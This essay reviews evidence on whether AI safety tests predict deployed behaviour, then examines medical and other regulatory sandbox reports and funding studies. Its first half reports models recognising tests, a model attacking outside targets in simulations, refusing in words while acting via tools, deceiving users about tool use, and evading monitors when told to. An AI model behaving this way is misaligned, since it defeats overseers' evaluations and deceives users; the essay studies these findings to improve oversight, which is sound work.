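Many AI models can now distinguish tests from real use with some accuracy. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. Changing the wording of the questions could move a model's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between many of the models.

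In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts from six groups of standard tests and from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. Most of the tests seemed to be identifiable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

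These models were answering a direct question. To estimate how often a model thinks of testing unprompted, testers search its written reasoning and answers. In AISI's sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra, and in 50.6% when the model reasoned for longest. In real conversations, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was in an alignment test only 0.018% of the time. The scenarios differ too much to rank the models, but the rates in tests are far higher than the rate in ordinary use.

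Better simulations make tests of ordinary work harder to distinguish from real use. Souly and colleagues built an imitation of a real coding assistant and gave it tasks taken from AISI staff. When models were asked to tell these transcripts from genuine ones, the best was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios. Souly and colleagues point out that a dangerous task may look suspicious in real use too. If a model would be just as suspicious of the same task there, its behaviour in the test is still representative.

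There is much less evidence about how far awareness of being tested changes behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Because the models behaved slightly better when told that the situation was real than when told that they would be graded, these averages do not support Nayan and colleagues' argument that test scores overstate how safe a model will be in use.

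Individual models varied much more. One introduction lowered a model's compliance by 44 percentage points, while calling the situation hypothetical raised another's by 30. Only 21 of the 140 effects were statistically significant. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on reasoning models, which also found effects that differed in size and direction. The models in Nayan and colleagues' study were small, and the researchers told them about the setting instead of letting them infer it, so the results may not apply to frontier models. But they suggest that no standard correction would work for every model.

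Clean test results can be much weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose 3,000 runs come out clean, so that the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.1%. If the model recognised 90% of the runs as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 300 runs provide any information, and the bound rises to 1%. If it recognised all of them, the runs set no bound, and another 30,000 runs of the same test would not set one either. By similar reasoning, Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model so often remarked on being tested and because Apollo had only three days.

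Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. When Astra attacked outside targets in AISI's simulations, its reasoning often mentioned that its surroundings might not be real. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the result is much less alarming. But models from other developers had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before exceeding their limits, so AISI could not dismiss the attacks and began further experiments.

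In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning more often showed signs of awareness that it was being tested (9.6% of cases compared with 2.8%). To check whether this awareness explained the difference in flags, OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown such signs. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. Awareness expressed in the models' reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the result does not rule out an effect from awareness that was not expressed there.

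### From the test setting to real use

The most direct way to check a test is to compare a forecast based on it with what happens after release. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same graders examined the new model's real conversations. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

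The method was good at predicting large changes. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, it correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases. The usual tests were right in 7, about what chance would produce. But for GPT-5.4 as a whole, the method did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half.

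The worst forecast was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The main cause was a mismatch between the simulated software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error for any misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

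This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers fixed their main GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated their method after the model's release. But it comes from a developer studying its own products, and it leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files. An institute that tests a model through a plain interface, without the company's search tool, filters or instructions, has a less faithful copy of the product than OpenAI had when it made the 21-fold error.

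Models that use tools are harder to test because they can refuse a request in words and still act on it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compares what six frontier models wrote with what they did in six regulated fields. Some models refused a harmful request in their text while attempting the forbidden action with a tool. This happened 219 times even when the instructions stressed safety. The wording of the instructions changed the rate of safe tool use by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. A regulator who reads only the chat, or who tests with different instructions from those a hospital will use, could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the model.

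The surrounding software also affects which faults appear. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests agents in 580 scenarios on software frameworks that companies use. More than half of the stronger models' failures came from leaving out a required tool call, whereas weaker models more often chose the wrong tool. A tester who watches only for forbidden actions can easily overlook an omitted step, such as a missing identity check.

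An assistant that keeps notes on its user may also behave differently after months of use. *MemEvoBench* (2026) offers a way to examine this by running an agent for three rounds and storing each answer where the agent can retrieve it later, while simulated users reward risky shortcuts and penalise caution. Real assistants are used for much longer than three rounds, and a test this short would not expose an email assistant that starts to obey strangers after forty messages.

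Safety institutes have found the same sensitivity in their own tests. In 2025, several of them jointly tested agents, with Singapore leading on data leaks and fraud and Britain on cybersecurity. They focused on methods rather than scores because, the AI Security Institute explained, earlier exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

### What improves the evidence

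Longer tests are the best-supported remedy for incomplete elicitation, at least in hacking and software engineering, where AISI saw results rise with the token limit. But lengthening a test doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. More runs help with rare failures, but slowly, because halving the upper bound on the failure rate takes twice as many runs. In practice, time limits how much testing can be done. In its 2024 plan, AISI expected automated tests to take a few days and its most thorough tests several weeks. Apollo's three days with Astra fall at the short end of that range.

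Deeper access to a model helps testers in several ways, though the evidence is uneven. Jones and colleagues relied mostly on the probabilities a model assigns to its words, which an ordinary customer may not be able to see. Nayan and colleagues found that in some models, internal signals still distinguished tests from real use even after rewording had pushed the models' own answers below chance. A tester who can read those signals may therefore detect a model's awareness of being tested when questioning does not.

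Access to a developer's data may improve forecasts more than access to the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to test how well an outsider could predict a model's behaviour. The typical error grew from 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent data to 2.44-fold, so outsiders can still make useful forecasts for chatbots without private data. Hiding the model's reasoning from the graders raised the error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be chance. The developer's records matter more for coding agents than for chatbots. An AI judge mistook simulated coding sessions for real ones 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator had the original session, the matching code and a database of past tool responses.

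The case for testing during training is more indirect. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness that it was being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control its written reasoning also grew during training. A tester who saw only the finished model would have missed the period when its behaviour was easiest to interpret. But early versions may differ from the released model in other ways, and neither finding shows that testing them improves forecasts.

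Monitoring after release has the advantage of scale. If ten million uses produce 1,000 failures, a monitor that catches half of them finds 500, while a thousand test runs will probably find none. Real traffic exposed the 21-fold error about calculator hacking. OpenAI now monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, but the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to try. Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has reached a user, and the developer owns the records unless a rule or an agreement provides otherwise.

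Repeated testing can reveal what a failure depends on. In one set of AISI's simulations, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A regulator could therefore require companies to state an agent's limits explicitly, although this did not prevent every attack. Results also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's life than between successive models. Changes to the product's instructions may explain part of this, but such changes also happen after release, and a pre-release test cannot account for those.

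### Which findings hold up best

These limits least affect positive findings about capability. If a model takes over a network in a test, it has the ability to do so, and a longer or more realistic test would not change that, although real defences may stop the model from using the ability. The main reasons to doubt such a finding are that the model may have cheated or seen the task before, and testers can check their records for both. A failed task is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if its score was still rising when it ran out of tokens.

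A successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but this finding can go out of date within days if the developer changes the filter. Findings about a particular use, such as the discovery that a chatbot leaked data in Mandarin, stay valid as long as the surrounding software and instructions don't change. These findings are often the easiest for a regulator to act on, because the test setting can be nearly the same as the real one.

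Findings about what a model tends to do are the least reliable, because the behaviour may be rare, the model may recognise the test, and the setting is artificial. These factors can distort the results in different directions. Comparing two models under identical conditions is safer than relying on either model's measured rate, unless one is much better at recognising the test. A regulator could reasonably demand a fix after a single reproducible failure. Before accepting a report that found no problems, it should ask how many runs the testers did, how much computing they allowed, and how often the model's output mentioned being tested.

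## What sandbox reports record about AI systems

Sandboxes should be especially useful for learning how an AI system behaves in a particular use. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, has published accounts of eleven products tested in its sandbox, the AI Airlock. Singapore has run a larger scheme, but its publications are mainly about how to test. The eleven Airlock cases do not represent sandboxes in general, because Spain's pilot for the AI Act, the British and Norwegian data protection sandboxes and the Financial Conduct Authority's live testing of AI may have produced a different mix of findings.

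The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers the first round, which ended in March 2025. The agency admitted five of 40 applicants, and four finished. For the second round, it picked seven of 51 applicants to fit three regulatory questions it wanted to explore, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Because of this selection, the cases cannot show how common any fault is among medical AI products.

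Some firms only took part in workshops, where experts discussed the product and imagined scenarios. Others tested their systems on a computer or on real patients' data, without letting the output affect anyone's care. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) states that the firms did all the second-round testing and analysis themselves. The agency helped frame the hypotheses and advised on methods.

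### A note-taker that added to the record

TORTUS listens to a medical consultation, transcribes it and drafts a clinical note, which the clinician must review before it enters the patient's record. Its maker, TORTUS AI, sells it as a Class I device, the lowest-risk category, in which firms certify their own products without an outside assessor. The category depends on the product's intended purpose, which for TORTUS is paperwork. Software that supplied diagnoses or treatment advice could belong in a higher class, so TORTUS AI tried to measure how often its software did so in the drafts.

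The company split each draft into short passages and checked each one against the transcript and anything the clinician had typed in. An AI model, GPT-5.2, then assessed whether each unsupported passage could change a diagnosis, change a prescription or affect a clinical decision in some other way. A single passage that could do so was enough to flag the whole note. In one example, a draft stated that a former office worker had no known exposure to asbestos. Nothing in the consultation supported this, and the statement could have led a doctor to dismiss an occupational lung disease.

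TORTUS AI compared drafts with two safeguards on and off. The first, the Shell, looks for unsupported statements in a draft and removes or rewrites them. The second, the Context Guardrail, screens the clinician's typed text for requests outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan. The company ran 100 simulated consultations, adding typed text meant to divert the software from its task. It also reprocessed 580 real consultations in the background, without storing the patients' data. The table gives the share of drafts with at least one flagged passage.

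| Safeguards | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

Both safeguards helped in the simulation, but only the Shell clearly helped in real consultations. The Guardrail had no significant effect on the share of flagged passages in each real note, probably because clinicians rarely try to manipulate their own software. With both safeguards on, the rate in real use was twice the simulated rate, so a regulator who had seen only the simulation would have overrated both the product and the Guardrail.

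The 39% figure is easy to misread because it refers to drafts that clinicians had not yet reviewed, from a version of the product with its protections off. The judge's third question is also very broad. The judge flagged standard advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, because the clinician had not given it. With both safeguards on, only about 1.3% of the passages in a real note were flagged on average. The published figures also appear to contain an error, since TORTUS AI reports flags in 10% of simulated notes overall but in 12% for the "other" category alone.

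Even so, the remaining rate would affect many consultations across a health service. For another part of the study, TORTUS AI sampled 53,681 real consultations in one week. If 20% of those drafts contained a flagged passage, clinicians would have had to catch the problem in about 10,700 drafts. Participants in the MHRA's workshops expected clinicians to check drafts less carefully as they came to trust the product, and suggested monitoring how long clinicians spend on review and how much they edit. The study did not measure how many flagged passages survived review.

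TORTUS AI had been using both safeguards before it joined the sandbox, so the test did not lead to a new one. During the sandbox, the company built the system for testing on real consultations. It concluded that the unsupported content could move its product into "Class IIa functional territory", the next class up, but the workshop participants could not agree on where the boundary lies. TORTUS AI still described its product as Class I when the report came out.

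The MHRA published the results and recommended changing its own guidance to make clear that a firm has to keep a product within its intended purpose for as long as it is in use, and to address features specific to AI. The agency also said it should consider publishing each product's statement of purpose, which nobody currently verifies for Class I devices. It did not propose a maximum rate of flagged notes.

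This record of a failure is unusually useful because it names the product, prints the instructions given to the AI judge and describes the simulated consultations. Most of those consultations came from public collections, so a rival firm could run much the same test. TORTUS AI had something to gain from publishing, because the results make its Shell look effective, and it recommended that makers of all such products consider a similar safeguard. But it also disclosed the less flattering 20%, which a company that was only advertising would probably have left out.

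### A guideline tool that did not answer

The second case, from the pilot round, includes a repair. AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions using guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. It retrieves relevant passages and then writes an answer based on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. AutoMedica wanted to know whether this method would prevent hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

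AutoMedica first tested an early version of SmartGuideline. It produced no hallucinations in 413 tests, while ChatGPT-4o, the general chatbot used for comparison, produced six in 80, all serious enough to influence diagnosis or treatment. But SmartGuideline failed to answer 35 of its questions (8.5%), while ChatGPT-4o answered all of its questions. Many of the questions concerned drugs, and SmartGuideline had access only to the guidelines. Its strict safety rules also made it less able to handle small differences in wording.

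AutoMedica then added some data from the British National Formulary, the standard British reference on prescribing, and tested a later version. Doctors questioned either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which was answering, and evaluators checked 436 answers from each.

| | Hallucinations | Failures to answer |
|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline, early version | 0 of 413 | 35 of 413 (8.5%) |
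| SmartGuideline, later version | 0 of 436 | 5 of 436 (1.1%) |
| ChatGPT-4o, second test | 23 of 436 (5.3%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

The later version still had some of the old fault. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needed a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

The improvement is large, although the two versions may have differed in more than the drug data. No hallucinations were found in 436 answers, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be up to about 0.7%. ChatGPT-4o had no special access to the guidelines, so the comparison supports looking things up before answering, but it doesn't show that SmartGuideline is safer than a doctor who opens the guideline.

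AutoMedica argued that a failure to answer carried no clinical risk because it left the doctor with no information to act on. That is reasonable if the doctor then consults the guideline, but less so if a doctor in a hurry takes the lack of an answer to mean that no guidance exists.

In October 2025 the MHRA recommended that its guidance encourage safety measures such as retrieval-augmented generation. It passed the pilot's findings to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises it on a new regulatory framework. The executive summary of the pilot report compares zero hallucinations with 23 but omits the unanswered questions, so an official who read only the summary would learn that the design worked but not that it initially had this drawback.

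### A rough count of eleven cases

The next table classifies the eleven cases by what the MHRA's two programme reports record about each. "System" means somebody tested the AI or the way people used it, and "workshop" means experts only discussed it.

| Product | Tested how | Failure recorded | Main regulatory question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoImpression (Philips) | System | AI judge misapplied the marking criteria | Can artificial data serve as evidence? |
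| SmartGuideline | System | Unanswered questions | How should firms manage the risk of hallucinations? |
| OncoFlow | System | Hallucinations, overgeneralised advice | How much must an AI explain? |
| FAMOS | System | Possible over-reliance by X-ray readers | How should firms monitor products in use? |
| TORTUS | System | Unsupported content in notes | When does paperwork become clinical advice? |
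| Safe Summarisation | System | None described | How can a firm plan updates in advance? |
| PANProfiler | System | None described | When does an update need a new assessment? |
| Octopath | Workshop | Accuracy varied from week to week | What should an AI's accuracy be measured against? |
| Nu (Numan) | Workshop | None described | When does coaching become medical? |
| Eye2Gene | Workshop | None described | How can a firm monitor a product for rare diseases? |
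| DeepX AI | Workshop | None described | How can a firm detect bias by skin tone? |

Five of the eleven cases clearly describe a failure, and Octopath is a borderline sixth. The MHRA built the programme around regulatory questions, and the other five cases are mainly about how existing rules apply. All five clear failures come from the seven cases with system tests, so the number of firms in a sandbox is a poor guide to how much the regulator learns about system behaviour.

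The count is rough, because another reader could classify Octopath or FAMOS differently and the firms' longer reports may describe failures that the MHRA left out of its summaries. The count also covers only one regulator and one industry.

The reported failures differ in kind and in the strength of the evidence for them. Philips used an AI model to grade summaries of radiology reports. The model tended to give high marks and treated missing content as a sign that a summary lacked support, whereas radiologists treated these as separate faults. This is a reason for caution about the TORTUS results, which also depend on an AI judge. In the second round, the MHRA concluded from NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool that such a judge is not enough on its own.

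FAMOS is a dashboard for monitoring AI products in hospitals. Its maker, Newton's Tree, studied clinicians in Leeds and Glasgow who read chest X-rays with help from AI. Over time the Glasgow readers agreed with the AI more often, while agreement in Leeds stayed about the same. All four Glasgow readers were trainees who worked irregular hours, including nights. Three of the four in Leeds had more than ten years' experience, and the Leeds sessions took place in normal working hours.

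The MHRA wrote that the pattern in these interim results "may suggest" automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough thought. The executive summary states more firmly that the pilot identified over-reliance. The more cautious wording is better supported, because the readers' rising agreement with the AI could also mean that they were learning when it was right.

Octopath, which examines tissue samples for cancer, detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that a high proportion of its detections were real. A test that treated the pathologists' count as the truth would have marked some correct detections as errors. The MHRA presents these figures as illustrations, so they are better evidence of this measurement problem than of how well Octopath performs.

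The regulator also learned from cases where nobody observed a failure, such as that of Nu, Numan's chatbot for coaching people in a weight-loss programme. In the workshop, experts accepted general advice on diet and exercise as non-medical, but became doubtful when an imagined future version explained a patient's own blood results. They gave weight to disclaimers when discussing products in the abstract, but judged concrete examples mostly by what the product did. A regulator can use these findings to write better guidance.

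### Singapore's lessons without results

The Singapore pilot that exposed the Mandarin leak ran from February to May 2025. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government agency IMDA, organised it and matched companies with outside testers. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that the pilot aimed to test whole applications because the foundation thought most existing work covered only the models inside them. Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal users, and in most cases a person checked the output. Almost all the applications were already in use, so the pilot involved little testing before release.

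The pilot's summary is mostly practical advice. Participants rarely used standard question sets because these did not match what their applications had to do. Most wrote their own, and some added simulated users or deliberate attacks. Participants recommended examining an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

In the AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), a tester working with Singapore's health technology agency concluded that fixed test sets could not capture how a real application changes with its context. The foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) concerns a hospital tool that summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports. The lessons include sending cases to a human when the tool reports low confidence, and citing the source text for each recommendation so that a reviewer can check it. A hospital could use this advice when buying a similar tool, but would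 still need to know how often the tool is wrong.

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent sandbox, and under its terms the government does not expect to be shown such error rates. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, test results stay with the firm and its tester unless one of them asks to share them. Participants publish a case study describing their methods and difficulties, but not their results. A firm can also refuse to have regulators involved. The terms do not require firms to disclose failures, though some become public, as the Mandarin leak did.

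These terms may well attract firms that would avoid a scheme that published their failures. Singapore has still produced guidance quickly. In January 2026, eight months after the pilot ended, IMDA issued its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, voluntary guidelines that draw on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. Sandbox participants use the kit to test for hallucination, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds on the kit and the sandbox.

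Singapore has therefore based general guidance on a sandbox without collecting a set of failure results. The sandbox contributed knowledge of how to test, which is valuable to an authority that wants firms to test better but would not help it decide which faults are common enough to need a rule.

### From one case to EU-wide knowledge

The EU's AI Act is meant to pass findings from individual firms to the bodies that write and revise the rules. Buscemi and colleagues, one of whom works at the European Commission's AI Office, divide this process into five stages: map, assess, report, learn and adapt.

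Suppose a national sandbox in the EU tested a tool like SmartGuideline. In the mapping stage, lawyers and engineers would turn the Act's accuracy requirement into a test. They would have to decide, for example, whether a failure to answer counts as an error. The firm would run the test in the assessment stage, then describe its methods and results in the reporting stage, in a form that others could compare. In the learning stage, authorities would combine this case with similar ones from other countries. Finally, they would adapt guidance, technical standards or the rules themselves.

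At each of the first three stages, an authority can learn something that a pass or fail does not record. Trying to design a test may reveal that two laws conflict, or that nobody has an adequate way to measure what the Act requires. Buscemi and colleagues warn that such lessons are easily lost unless somebody records them separately from the compliance result. They also expect many findings to be specific to one use, so an authority may learn little about a diagnostic tool from a result for a bank's chatbot. They say general knowledge comes from accumulating many cases.

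*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how evidence would pass from firms to the European Commission. Firms produce the evidence, and the Commission can adopt detailed rules or propose amendments. One firm's experience is too weak a signal to prompt the Commission to act, so bodies between them, including national authorities, the AI Office and the AI Board, have to combine evidence from many firms and pass it on.

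Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also defend some legal uncertainty. If a law already fixed every metric and threshold, lawyers and engineers would have no reason to work out together what a requirement should mean in practice. But the surveys they cite associate this uncertainty with hesitant investment and uneven preparation for compliance among firms. The argument for uncertainty is strongest for a new technology with no settled tests, and weakens as authorities gain experience.

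Both works are mainly conceptual, and Buscemi and colleagues concede that their scheme does not prescribe how to turn a legal concept into a measurement, which is the hardest step. They do set out four conditions for a sandbox to produce wider learning, following Allen's review of financial sandboxes. The sandbox must have objectives set in advance, keep negative results, report evidence in comparable forms, and have a way to feed its findings into guidance or rules. The EU has little experience of AI sandboxes, so the Airlock serves as a rough test of how hard these conditions are to meet, although it involves one national regulator instead of 27 countries.

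The Airlock did well on the first condition. Firms stated hypotheses, and AutoMedica calculated in advance how many answers it needed to detect a difference in hallucinations. Its record on negative results is mixed. The MHRA published the Guardrail's lack of effect and SmartGuideline's unanswered questions, but the executive summary omits the unanswered questions. The pilot report also has case studies only for the four firms that finished, though one on the fifth might have been as informative. An EU sandbox could lose more information, because the Commission sees an exit report only if the firm agrees.

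The reports' weakest point is that their results are hard to compare. The reported hallucination rate was 3.4% for OncoFlow, which helps to plan cancer treatment, and zero for AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, while 39% of TORTUS's unprotected notes had unsupported and potentially important content. These figures cannot be used to rank the products, because AutoMedica relied on human evaluators and counted false answers, whereas TORTUS AI used an AI judge and counted any note with a single flagged passage. If one regulator cannot combine the results of its eleven cases, 27 national authorities will find it harder still unless they agree on measurements first. This is a problem for Deckenbrunnen and colleagues' defence of uncertainty, since leaving the measurements open also makes evidence harder to combine.

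The MHRA has a way to use its findings in its rules. Its expert committee includes NHS bodies, the data protection regulator and the organisations that assess higher-risk devices, and the findings go to the National Commission. Of the 31 recommendations in the second programme report, 13 are for the MHRA itself, and most of these concern new or clearer guidance. But the MHRA states that the report is not formal guidance. Woodnewton, a research agency that evaluated the second round, found that participants were very satisfied with the programme, but their most consistent concern was that it had yet to produce clearer guidance and changes in policy.

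One recommendation was a legal mechanism that would let a firm agree planned updates with its assessor and then make them without a full reassessment each time. A draft regulation with such a mechanism appeared while the MHRA was preparing its report. The mechanism covers only products that need an outside assessor, so a Class I product such as TORTUS could not use it. The agency has three more years of funding from April 2026, which gives it time to turn more of its recommendations into guidance. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) cautions that the reports are only a snapshot of each firm's wider testing, so guidance based on them will also need evidence from elsewhere.

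### Why frontier developers are mostly absent

None of the eleven products in the Airlock came from a frontier model developer, and the largest company involved was Philips. The schemes' rules explain much of the absence of frontier developers. The Airlock is for medical devices, and developers do not generally sell general-purpose chatbots as medical devices. Singapore's sandbox tests applications and explicitly excludes the underlying models. In the EU, national sandboxes give priority to small firms, while the AI Office oversees general-purpose models.

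Sandbox benefits are probably also less useful to a frontier developer. A small firm gets free advice from a regulator or an introduction to a specialist tester, while OpenAI or Google can hire its own lawyers and testers and already deals with the safety institutes. This is an inference, since the reports do not record whether any large developer considered applying.

The clearest exception is a separate sandbox for AI agents that Google and three government bodies ran in Singapore for about four months. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox*, a law firm's summary of the results published in May 2026, reports strong potential for automating work such as quality checks on government websites and apps, along with risks to oversight, cybersecurity and privacy. Google took part as the government's partner, not as a firm whose regulator was supervising a trial.

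Some products in the sandboxes use large models whose developers do not take part. OncoFlow compared several such models, including DeepSeek R1, and TORTUS AI used one from OpenAI as its judge. Firms in the Airlock pointed out that an outside supplier can alter a model in ways that are hard to trace to any single update, which makes it difficult to keep a product within its intended purpose. Safe Summarisation's update plan classes a change of model as major or minor based partly on whether the new model belongs to the same family. The device maker can repeat its tests after each change, but only the model's developer knows in detail what changed.

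## What statistical studies and interviews show about sandbox learning

Reports on individual products, like those from the AI Airlock, cannot show what difference a sandbox made, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Researchers need a comparison group to find out. They have come closest with the FCA's sandbox for financial firms in Britain, although they mainly measured financial outcomes.

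### Funding after the British sandbox

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) followed firms from the first five sandbox rounds, in which the FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants. A later revision used records of investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019 and had enough data on 56 firms, mostly start-ups. Because the firms entered in batches, the researchers could compare those already in the sandbox with those that would enter later. They also compared 54 of the firms with 158 similar ones that never entered.

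In the two years after entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% (roughly $700,000) more capital than later entrants. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. The comparison with firms outside the sandbox gave similar results. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of the outside firms. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of the quarters studied, so the 15% figure depends partly on how the statistical model treats zeros. The change in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret.

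The FCA chose firms that it thought had a genuine innovation, and it does not publish the names of those it rejected. Comparing early with later entrants reduces selection bias, because the FCA chose both groups. But timing could still bias the comparison, since a firm might apply just as its business is taking off, or delay raising money until the FCA accepts it. Selection bias could be greater in the survival figures, because they compare firms the FCA chose with firms it may never have considered. Cornelli and colleagues caution that entry was not random.

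Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five rounds and found less benefit to participants. They distinguished between screening, where the sandbox attracts and admits better firms, and momentum, where taking part improves them. Their 38 sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for 38 matched start-ups. But the sandbox firms raised money less often after entry (16.2% of quarters) than before it (19.6%). Hellmann and colleagues concluded that screening mattered more than momentum.

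The two studies conflict less than they seem to. After adjusting for industry and date, Hellmann and colleagues estimated that entering a sandbox lowered a firm's chance of raising money by 1.4 percentage points. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6, which includes the 3.1-point rise in the other study. A benefit to participants is therefore plausible but uncertain. The evidence that participants differed from other firms before entry is consistent with theory about voluntary schemes, but neither study examined whether their products had different faults.

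### What the funding figures leave out

Cornelli and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the sandbox reduced the information asymmetry between firms and their investors. The increase in funding was larger for young firms, and larger from foreign and first-time investors, who usually know less about a firm. These investors could find the FCA's acceptance of a firm reassuring even if the FCA learned nothing during the test. Conversely, a firm whose product fails badly in a trial may give the regulator its most useful case but raise no money and close, so the trial would be classed as a failure on both capital raised and survival.

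Hellmann and colleagues' study contains a more indirect sign of learning. After a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. This may be because newcomers can copy an arrangement the regulator has already accepted. For example, a crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves after short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment even if the first one closed. However, the effect was statistically significant in only some of the quarters tested, and growing interest in an industry could have attracted both the sandbox firms and the newcomers.

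### Allen's doubts and the replies

Allen argues that a decade of experience with financial sandboxes gives little support for AI sandboxes. She writes that the available studies suggest that participants benefit, but do not show that regulation improved or that the public gained.

Allen has other doubts about sandbox learning besides unrepresentative participants and regulatory capture. She argues that regulators learn nothing from a sandbox about firms that claim the law does not apply to them, which may be the firms they most need to understand. A regulator that wants "its" firms to succeed may also be reluctant to share what it learns with other regulators. Allen cites the law professor Doug Sarro, who studied Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency platforms and found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they already knew, or after it had caused serious and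 visible harm to consumers.

Allen also thinks there may be cheaper ways to learn. She cites a 2019 report by a United Nations working group and a Cambridge research centre, which found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandboxes without a live test. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for the report had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. Regulators might learn much of the same from an innovation hub, an office that answers firms' questions without relaxing any rules.

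Allen's case against AI sandboxes relies partly on doubts from 2024 about whether generative AI was useful at all, with examples such as a model that miscounted the letters in a word. Those doubts are now badly outdated, but her argument about learning does not depend on them.

Supporters reply that legislation is too slow for AI. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, points out that the EU first drafted its AI Act before ChatGPT existed, whereas a sandbox can adjust quickly to a new kind of system. But that speed is of little use if the lessons take years to be written into rules.

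Many AI sandboxes do not relax the law, so Allen's main objection to financial sandboxes, that they do, does not apply to them. The data protection sandboxes in Britain and Norway grant no exemptions, and the EU's AI sandboxes will protect participants from fines without changing their obligations. *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a CybeRights Center policy note from a Brussels workshop, says that many sandboxes have led regulators to clarify their guidance rather than lower their standards.

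This reply concedes Allen's point that regulators can learn without loosening rules. The remaining dispute is whether a regulator learns more from months of work on one product than from an innovation hub that costs the same. Most of the evidence on this comes from regulators themselves.

### What Norwegian officials said they learned

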